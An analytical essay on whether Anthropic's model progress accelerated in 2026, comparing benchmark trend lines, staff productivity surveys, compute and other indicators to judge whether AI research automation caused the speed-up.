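The distance above the old line is a better summary than the slope ratio because it doesn't depend on the breakpoint. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend, which puts it about five months ahead at 13.6 points a year.

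### The fivefold threshold

Anterola and colleagues applied their common threshold to Mythos Preview. The rule requires a gap of at least three months between the two models, which excludes Opus 4.6, so they went back 134 days, to the release date of Opus 4.5. They read the scores off Anthropic's chart as 161 and 145:

(161 − 145)/134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Their baseline for Anthropic was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.66. With the later baseline of 13.6, it would be 3.2.

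The reading of 145 is probably too low. Anthropic's fit with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 rises by 28.8 points a year, which is 10.6 points over those 134 days, not 16. If Opus 4.5 scored about 150, the ratio falls to 1.8 with the higher baseline and 2.2 with the lower one. None of these ratios is close to five, so the verdict holds. The same data would be much less useful for testing a twofold threshold, because a 5-point error in reading one dot on a chart can move the ratio from one side of two to the other.

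### "Eight months of progress in two"

Some outside readers took the highest ratio, 4.3, at face value. At 4.3 times the old pace, two months would bring 8.6 months of ordinary progress. Reading the scores off the chart gives a smaller figure. Opus 4.6 seems to have scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, an 8-point gain that would normally have taken Anthropic six months.

One extrapolation of the faster pace converted the AECI gain into time horizons and put Mythos Preview at 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. If the horizon then doubled every month, models would be able to do more than five years of human work by the end of 2026, though even the extrapolation's proponent thought this unlikely.

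There are several objections to the claim that Anthropic made eight months of progress in two. First, the two months are the time between two releases, not the time it took to make the second model. Work on the two models very likely overlapped, and Mythos Preview may include ideas and training that began long before February.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its models had been behind the leaders on Epoch AI's public ECI, and a company can close such a gap quickly without the field as a whole speeding up. The record score on that index kept rising at its earlier pace up to June 2026.

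Another possibility is that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its models, but Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as an Opus model, which suggests that it was several times larger. A company can repeat the gain from moving to a larger class of model only by moving to a larger class again.

Finally, most of the benchmarks in the AECI are Anthropic's own. A company that uses internal tests to guide its research is likely to improve faster on them than on tests it has never seen. A real gain could therefore look larger on the AECI than it would on outside tests.

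### What the evidence supported in April

An analyst could have said with fair confidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's old trend. Its strength in computer security, the reason Anthropic restricted access to it, supported this conclusion. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

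However, the evidence was not overwhelming. When Anthropic rescored Mythos Preview in June, the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.7 points below the central estimate, which would still put the model about 3 points above the old line. If the true uncertainty is twice as large, the interval reaches almost down to the line.

Nobody could tell from a single model whether this was a one-off jump or the start of an acceleration. Anthropic credited the gain to its human researchers and said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

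It would have been useful in April to write down what each explanation implied for later models. If the jump was a one-off, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the rate had doubled, the gap should grow by 13.6 points a year, and if the rate were 4.3 times as high, it should grow by about 45 points a year.

### The models that followed

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, well within the error. This was weak evidence against an acceleration. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was not a frontier model and did not enter the slope calculation. It also came out only 51 days after Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, which left little time for Mythos Preview to affect Opus 4.7.

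The first real test came on 9 June with Claude Mythos 5. Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. The table gives the AECI scores and 95% intervals that Anthropic published with both models.

| Model | Score in June | Score in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | – | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
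| Mythos 5.1 | – | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

Anthropic refits the whole index each time, so only scores in the same column can be safely compared. Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between June and September, although the model had not changed. Comparing Mythos 5.1's September score with Mythos 5's June score gives a gain of 0.7 points in twelve weeks, or 3 points a year. Comparing the two models' September scores gives a gain of 2.5 points, or 11 a year.

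In the June column, the score rose 2.4 points in the 63 days from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, equal to 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was inconsistent with the kind of acceleration in which each model's gains feed into the next. The data did not support so firm a conclusion. If the rate had doubled, Mythos 5 would have gained 4.7 points, only 2.3 more than it did, and each score may be off by 3 or 4. Some of that error affects both models equally and cancels out, but probably not enough to rule out a doubling after two months.

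By September the case was stronger. Adding the two gains gives 4.9 points in the 147 days since Mythos Preview.

| Rate since Mythos Preview | Expected gain by 1 September |
|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year, the old rate | 5.5 points |
| 28.8 points a year, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 11.6 points |
| 67.4 points a year, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 27.1 points |
| Actual gain of the released models | 4.9 points |

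The steepest slope was clearly wrong, and even the lower one was hard to reconcile with the released models. Anthropic now described the jump as "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward", which matches developer B in the first section's example.

Mythos 5.1's September interval, however, extends 3.8 points below its central estimate and 7.0 above it. When a model passes nearly all the available tests, the results can rule out that it is much weaker than estimated, but not that it is much stronger. A shortage of hard benchmarks could therefore hide part of an acceleration.

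Individual tests gave mixed results. In one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to make a small language model train faster. In June, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, and it repeated them on identical hardware. Mythos Preview's result rose by 43%, while Opus 4.6's rose by only 2%.

| Model | Training speed-up | Compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16 times | – |
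| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 31 times | 1.9 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 61 times | 2.0 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 70 times | 1.1 |

On this task, Mythos Preview continued a fast trend that had begun earlier, and progress then slowed. METR, which tested successive models before release, described Mythos 5 as roughly on trend. It reported that Mythos 5.1's results on a different training task were consistent with an above-trend increase in specific skills useful for AI research. It also found that the model remained below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement.

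### Model sizes and restricted release

A company's trend line usually mixes models of different sizes. Anthropic's frontier models were Sonnets and Opuses until February 2026 and then came from the larger Mythos class, so the bend in April coincides with a move to larger models. An analyst could try to avoid this problem by following one class at a time. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both stayed on the old trend line, which suggests that the larger size accounts for much of the jump.

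Opus 5 complicates this explanation. In July, Anthropic judged its AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, and in September its AECI score was 1.3 points higher. If Mythos 5 was still between 5 and 6 points above the old line, Opus 5 must have been about as far above it. The smaller class therefore made its own jump about three months after the larger one. Either the advance behind Mythos Preview did not come mainly from size, or Anthropic found a way to pass the larger model's abilities on to a smaller one, for example by training Opus 5 on the larger model's output.

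The classes are thus not independent. If Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to help train Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are on the old line, those models might have fallen below it without that help. Price is also an imperfect guide to size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's, which could just as easily reflect cheaper computing as a smaller model.

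Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so analysts have to decide which models to count and from what date. Someone who tracked only generally available models would have seen Opus 4.7 and 4.8 continue the old trend, then a jump on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. The jump would have looked the same size but appeared two months later. With the breakpoint still at Opus 4.6, the slope ratio would have been about 2.3 instead of 3.6.

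Restricted access also makes scores harder to check. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, but most researchers could not run benchmarks on it. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic for the broad AECI score, and Anthropic's safety obligations depended on that score.

### Did the bend persist?

Among released models, progress jumped and then returned to its earlier pace. But Anthropic also had unreleased models, including two it had no plans to make public, which it called Model 1 and Model 2 in its August risk report. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace included unreleased models.

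METR's assessment rejects a jump alone as the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and agrees, but finds that a jump plus a smaller acceleration also fits the data well. METR's line rises by 29 points a year. In dprkay's version, Mythos Preview accounts for part of that rise, and the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. METR's faster period covers about a year, and subtracting the 5.8-point jump from a gain of 29 points leaves about 23, or 1.5 times an old rate of 15. The timing also favours a jump. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, but when Anthropic moved its breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the earlier slope rose only from 15.5 to 15.7. Opus 4.6 was therefore close to the old trend line, and the scores up to February show little sign that the pace had already doubled.

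Both estimates rely on a few unreleased models that outsiders know very little about. dprkay had to guess which of them belonged to the Mythos class. METR (2026) later identified one, called "Model 3 Early" in its assessment, as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The last part of a chart's line will also look too steep if the chart dates older models by their public release and newer ones by when staff first used them.

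Progress probably accelerated to perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the old rate, and the acceleration may have begun before or after Mythos Preview. The fourfold acceleration that one could read into the April chart did not happen. Anthropic's statement in September that the jump was a one-time event now looks premature. The statement was correct for the released models, but those did not include the company's most capable ones.

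## Finding out whether AI research automation is the cause

Even if Anthropic's progress has accelerated, AI may not be the cause. To find out, an analyst has to identify the inputs to AI progress and which of them changed.

### Which input changed?

A model improves when its developer trains it with more computing power or uses better methods that get more out of the same power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. If the pace doubles, the combined effect grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

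Better methods come from researchers, who have ideas and write code, and from experiments, which use computing power of their own.

| What changed | What an analyst would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger training runs, with a return to the old pace when spending slows |
| Experiment compute | More or larger experiments per researcher |
| Human staff | Faster growth in the number of researchers |
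| A new method devised by people | A change in pace soon after the company adopts it |
| AI assistance | More work per researcher, then faster progress some months later |

Lorica reports that METR, which saw Anthropic's data on training compute and staffing, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The improvement must then have come mainly from better methods, but this doesn't show whether people, AI or extra experiments produced them.

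### Measuring better methods

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing power a newer method needs for the same result. If last year's method needed 100 units to reach a given score and this year's needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. A company can measure this by training models with both methods. Outsiders usually estimate it by fitting an equation to the scores, training compute and dates of many published models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used this approach and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 5.3).

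The range is wide partly because computing power and methods improve together. Suppose a score depends on training compute *C* and time *t*:

score = *a* ln *C* + *bt*

If ln *C* grows steadily by *g* a year, the score rises by *ag* + *b* a year, and many combinations of *a* and *b* give the same total. Only models that depart from the steady growth in compute, such as a small model released late, help to separate *a* from *b*. Companies also keep the training compute of many leading models secret. Some methods save little compute in a small model but a lot in a large one, so the estimate also depends on the model size the analyst uses for the comparison.

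Analysts also disagree about what share of progress comes from methods rather than compute. The share is half in Anthropic's example, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about two thirds. If training compute triples each year, methods contribute a threefold yearly gain if their share is half and a ninefold gain if it is two thirds.

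### Why productivity uplift is not a progress multiplier

If AI lets researchers do four times as much work, progress does not become four times as fast. They still have to wait for experiments, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which their extra work does not speed up. Redwood Research estimates the effect in two steps:

research speed = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

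progress multiplier = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

With a fourfold uplift and no extra compute, research runs 2.1 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires about a 5.3-fold uplift. The exponents are uncertain, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the labour exponent. Over that range, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

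Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping progress at twice its old pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, perhaps a tenfold uplift after several months.

"Uplift" has several meanings. Redwood Research's formula uses the strictest, in which employees do everything faster, including thinking, reading and meetings. Having four times as many employees would help much less than having everyone work four times faster, because people have to coordinate and some work can't be split up. A survey may instead measure how long today's tasks would take without AI. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of four hours has a 24-fold uplift on that chart, but might never have made it by hand.

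The volume of code gives a less subjective estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a personal analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that nothing else has sped up. Under those assumptions, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work.

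The uplift estimate is sensitive to the quality of the code. Kwa roughly estimates from a METR trial that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If so, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, which Redwood Research's formula converts to a progress multiplier of 1.4, so eight times as much code might mean only 40% faster progress.

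### Anthropic's April figures

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed technical staff about how much Claude Mythos Preview helped them compared with no AI assistance. The geometric mean of their answers was an uplift of about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take an uplift of about fortyfold.

Anthropic did not publish its formula, but a simple rule shows what these figures imply. Suppose a 1% increase in uplift always raises the multiplier by *ε*%, where *ε* is called the elasticity:

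multiplier = uplift^*ε*

If a 40-fold uplift doubles progress, *ε* = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold uplift then multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Both numbers are inferences, not figures from Anthropic. "Roughly" ten times is imprecise, but if doubling progress took between a 20-fold and an 80-fold uplift, the present multiplier would still be between 1.2 and 1.4.

Other forecasters expect a doubling much sooner. The next table applies the same rule to their estimates. The last column uses the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally reported in autumn 2026, according to Cotra.

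| Source | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied elasticity | Multiplier at 4-fold uplift | Multiplier at 12-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Cotra | 10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | 0.42 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double progress. People who accept the same survey can therefore disagree about whether a company has reached a twofold threshold if they choose different elasticities.

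Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, but Redwood's own formula comes close to it under pessimistic assumptions. If the exponent on labour is 0.3 and methods account for half of progress, as in Anthropic's example, doubling the overall rate of progress takes a 39-fold uplift in labour. Anthropic's estimate is therefore possible, but only if experiment compute matters much more than labour.

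Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold uplift. In April it guessed that the uplift was about 1.55 times, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent answering it and the company's view of the result.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the upward bend in its trend was not an AI-caused doubling.

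Anthropic's most direct argument against AI research automation as the cause was that it could trace the gains to particular advances by human researchers. In interviews, the people involved said they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic showed external reviewers more detail, but the public cannot check this claim because the advances are secret. Interviews also identify who had an idea more reliably than they measure how much time AI saved. A researcher might come up with an idea without AI's help, but do so months earlier because AI had written the code for several failed experiments.

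Anthropic also argued that any AI contribution to the bend came from models earlier than Mythos Preview. This is correct about timing but a poor reason for reassurance. As Redwood Research points out, if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

The gap between uplift and progress is a better argument. Every estimate in the table puts the multiplier below two for a fourfold uplift, and if staff overestimated their uplift, the multiplier would be even lower. But the argument depends on an elasticity that Anthropic did not publish.

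Anthropic investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first appeared, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's plan. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly checked positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported. AI can also speed up research without making any discoveries, for example by halving the time needed for hundreds of routine experiments.

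Anthropic's verdict relied most on its experience of using Mythos Preview, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample, the share of the wider group who thought it already could might be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

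METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR added that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers.

An AI-caused doubling in April still looks unlikely, mainly because it would require the higher estimates of both uplift and elasticity to be right. A multiplier of 1.3 or 1.5 is much harder to rule out.

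### The delay before AI's help shows up

A model's score reflects the AI help researchers had while developing it. Suppose the factor by which AI speeds up research rises steadily from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, and the gains take four months to show up in finished models. November's models would then reflect July's factor of about 1.4. An analyst who compared November's scores with a November staff survey would underestimate AI's effect on progress.

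The analyst should therefore compare the slope with surveys from several months earlier. The right delay is uncertain and depends on the type of improvement. A company might adopt a better fine-tuning method within weeks, but it can't use a better model design until the next large training run.

The delay also means that AI's share of an acceleration can change while the acceleration lasts. METR thinks this happened at Anthropic, where other factors probably mattered more than AI at first. If the pace was about twice the old rate throughout, those factors must have contributed less as AI contributed more, which is possible because the gain from a new training method can run out. Or the pace may have risen during the year, which would not show up in a single straight line fitted to the scores.

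### What trials and surveys have found

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed AI had made them faster, by about 20% according to Kwa.

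METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 from it, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people AI helped most. If half of all developers had an uplift of 2 and the other half had an uplift of 1.1, and the first half refused to join, the trial would measure an uplift of 1.1.

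METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on any one task.

| Evidence | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, February to June 2025 | Randomised tasks | 0.84 |
| METR trial, begun August 2025 | Randomised tasks, probably biased downwards | 1.04 to 1.2 |
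| METR survey of engineers and researchers | Self-reports | About 2 |
| Kwa, Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code output and an economic model | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic staff, seven months before the April survey | Self-reports | 1.25 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Self-reports | About 4 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal self-reports | About 12 |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the people, tools and definitions differ. Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models and may have chosen tasks that suit those models. The 2025 trial is still a reason to discount self-reports, because the developers who took part overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. The same error would reduce Anthropic's uplift from 4 to about 2.8, close to Kwa's estimate, though nobody knows whether the error is as large at Anthropic.

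The rise in the self-reports may be more reliable than their level. If staff always overestimate by the same factor, that factor cancels out in the ratio between two surveys, and a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months would then be a real 3.2-fold increase. But people may overestimate more as they become more enthusiastic, or as AI takes over work they no longer do themselves and so find harder to judge.

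METR (2026) explains that benchmarks are easy to repeat but can overstate how useful a model is in practice, while trials are closer to real work but very expensive. The results of both are also hard to convert into an estimate of the effect on research.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. They derived this figure from METR's estimates of the overall pace and of AI's share of the acceleration (about 80%), so it is not an independent measurement.

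At METR's main estimate of 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, or 0.72, AI alone would give a multiplier of 1.72. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3, and the 80% is a guess based largely on redacted evidence. The next table shows how much the estimate could vary. Its lower value for AI's share, 44%, is implied by one critic's argument.

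| Overall pace | AI's multiplier if its share is 80% | AI's multiplier if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift are consistent with a multiplier of 1.7, but they support it only weakly because a wide range of other uplifts would fit it too. A multiplier of 1.7 requires a 17-fold uplift at Anthropic's April elasticity but only a 3.7-fold uplift under Redwood Research's formula.

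Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 multiplier. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. In the median remaining future, AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

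The result also surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who, Mowshowitz reports, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Such an unexpected result is a good reason to revise a forecasting model, but it is also a good reason to check the result itself, because everything the filtered forecasts add depends on METR's estimate of AI's share.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% share METR attributes to AI is too high. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company should also buy *K* times as much experiment compute. By Redwood Research's formula, research then runs *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for compute. METR ruled out faster growth in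 training compute as the explanation, but that does not rule out more compute for experiments.

This calculation assumes that compute does not become more expensive as the company buys more. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. More fundamentally, the acceleration cannot be simply divided between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, removing AI would remove most of the acceleration. Capping experiment compute would also remove part of it. The 80% and the 44% may therefore be reasonable answers to different questions.

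If Anthropic did expand its experiments in this way, AI also needed to help less than most estimates suggest. By Redwood Research's formula, a 2.5-fold uplift from AI would double progress if experiment compute also grew 2.5-fold. Without the extra compute, doubling progress would take a 5.3-fold uplift.

The acceleration may instead have started with a training method. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that the 2024 speed-up on the ECI came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not show a similar break until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from large-scale training of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did.

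This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more at first. But it does not show what has sustained the pace since then, and METR drew its conclusion about the current cause from data that nostalgebraist could not see. Later scores could help distinguish the two explanations, because a delayed gain from reasoning models should leave Anthropic on a steady or slowing trend, whereas a strong feedback loop should make progress keep accelerating. It would be even more useful if Anthropic published how much reinforcement learning it did and when.

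### Should a threshold depend on the cause?

Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause because it is meant to detect a feedback loop early. A company that hires many researchers or buys more chips may speed up, but it will eventually run short of money, people or electricity. If AI is causing the speedup, each improvement can lead to another, so the same pace today may be followed by a much faster one next year. The cause also affects which policies would work. Tadepalli argues that rules restricting experiment compute become more attractive if that compute explains much of the acceleration.

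Any acceleration gives safety work less time to keep up, whatever its cause, and Anterola and colleagues accept this as the case for ignoring the cause. If models that can help build biological weapons arrive two years early, it hardly matters to the people preparing for them whether AI assistance or a larger budget was the reason.

Kwa shows how a threshold based only on AI's contribution could be crossed late. In one scenario, experiment compute grows eightfold over two years while AI's uplift reaches 3.5, which would double the speed of research by itself. With the added compute, research is already 5.1 times as fast by then. This figure overstates the acceleration in progress, because compute has been growing at about this rate for years and has partly offset the increasing difficulty of research. Still, AI's contribution can be much smaller than the total change.

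Outsiders can estimate the pace of progress from test scores, but most of the evidence about its cause is inside the company, which has an interest in the answer. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the effect was below a factor of two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an effect above two seemed plausible.

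A better design would investigate when the pace of progress crossed a threshold, then choose a response based on the cause. If progress exceeded a set multiple of a fixed baseline, the company would have to strengthen its security and give outside reviewers its data on staffing, computing power and AI use. If the reviewers found that a temporary surge in spending caused the acceleration, the company could avoid the measures designed for a feedback loop. If the evidence was unclear, those measures would apply until the company could show another cause.

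Anthropic already checks the overall pace of progress first, reasoning that AI can't have caused an acceleration if there hasn't been one. That check can miss AI's contribution when it only offsets a slowdown, so companies should also report uplift and AI use at regular intervals, even while the trend is steady.

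## Using other indicators and combining the evidence

A company's models improve only some months after its researchers become more productive, so data on how the company does its research could give an earlier warning than test scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen metrics, mostly of this kind, and warns that many of them lag because they record automation that has already happened. They can still change before test scores do, because automation comes before any progress it causes.

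| Indicator | Leads or lags test scores | Who can see it | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks done by AI | Leads | The company | New kinds of task, looser definitions |
| Experiments per researcher | Leads | The company | More computing power, smaller experiments |
| Number of researchers | Unclear, and may rise before it falls | The company, and partly the public | Funding, the job market |
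| Computing power's share of research spending | Leads slightly | The company | Chip prices, larger training runs |
| Gap between internal and released models | Leads public scores | The company and its outside reviewers | Safety testing, launch plans |
| Revenue | Lags | Investors, and partly the public | Market share, prices |
| Price of computing power | Could do either | Anyone | Chip supply, ordinary demand |
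| Open problems solved | Lags | Anyone | How many problems people try |

### Signs inside the companies

Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has used this scale to describe its own work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude is at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

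It is hard to convert such a share into a speed. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, then

speed = 1/(1 − *s*)

| Share done by AI | 26% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible speed-up | 1.35 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Raising the share of work that AI does from zero to 26% can speed up the work by at most 35%, though the rise looks large on a chart. Going from 95% to 99%, by contrast, raises the maximum possible speed fivefold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that one task only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, may hold everything back, and that automating it could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation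 is coming, but the share alone cannot show how close it is.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that the measure ignores how AI changes what a company works on. If researchers ask AI for a hundred charts that nobody would have drawn by hand, AI's share of the work rises, but the original work takes as long as before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. An agent's day is not equivalent to a person's, though. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

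Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period and expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these metrics. Anthropic likewise says its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret because they could move in either direction. A company that automates research may eventually need fewer people, but until then each person becomes more valuable, so it may hire more. Computing power's share of research spending should rise as AI replaces labour, but prices affect it too. If a company spends $3 billion of its research budget on computing power and $1 billion on everything else, the share is 75%. A 30% rise in the price of computing power would raise the share to about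 80% even with no change in automation.

The gap between internal and released models shows how much of the frontier outsiders are missing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open mathematical problems by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that outsiders did not know how far Astra was ahead of the released models at mathematics. For a company that improves steadily,

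gap in points = rate of progress × delay before release

If scores rise 14 points a year and the company releases each model after a two-month delay, the gap is 2.3 points. The gap doubles if the rate of progress doubles or if the delay grows to four months, so an analyst needs to know the delay as well as the scores.

### Revenue and the price of computing power

Todd favours revenue as an indicator because it is hard to manipulate, since customers pay only for AI they find useful. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted this could last, because Anthropic could not get enough computing power to serve so many customers.

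In May, Todd proposed watching Anthropic's revenue growth once the company accounted for most of the industry's revenue and could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI. If its revenue kept growing about tenfold a year, the whole field would have accelerated. If growth slowed to OpenAI's three- to fourfold, the earlier acceleration would have come from a change in market share. Revenue lags capability because customers take time to adopt new models, but revenue also pays for the computing power used for later models.

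The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's review. On the old trend it would have fallen by 11% over those months, so it was 46% above trend. Todd expects the price to approach the value of the work AI can do. An H100, a common AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten copies of a model like GPT-5. If each copy could do work worth $50 an hour, about the wage of an American office worker, the chip would be worth up to $500 an hour.

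This price is public, and it could rise before any benchmark score does if buyers expect AI to become much more useful. But a chip shortage or a popular product would also raise it. Todd wondered whether the rise was only a temporary effect of Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic products that use a lot of computing power.

### A change that needs no delicate test

Some indicators have decades of history from before AI could affect them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 problems people or AI had resolved in each period. They resolved 32 in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any one of those years was four.

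To see how strong this evidence is, assume that solutions arrive independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number in six months is λ, the chance of exactly *k* solutions is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k*/*k*!

| Assumed normal rate | Expected in six months | Chance of 32 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 a year, the highest average that the 1992 to 2025 total allows | 0.46 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 4 a year, the old record | 2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
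| 40 a year, ten times the old record | 20 | 0.8% |

The conclusion would stand even if the baseline were wrong by a factor of ten. An analyst who picked the six months with hindsight would have to allow for the few hundred other periods they might have picked, but this makes no practical difference to probabilities this small. Solutions may also come in clusters, because one new method can settle several problems. Even if every breakthrough settled four problems at once and the old record of four solutions a year were the normal rate, the chance of 32 solutions in six months would be about 1 in 16 million.

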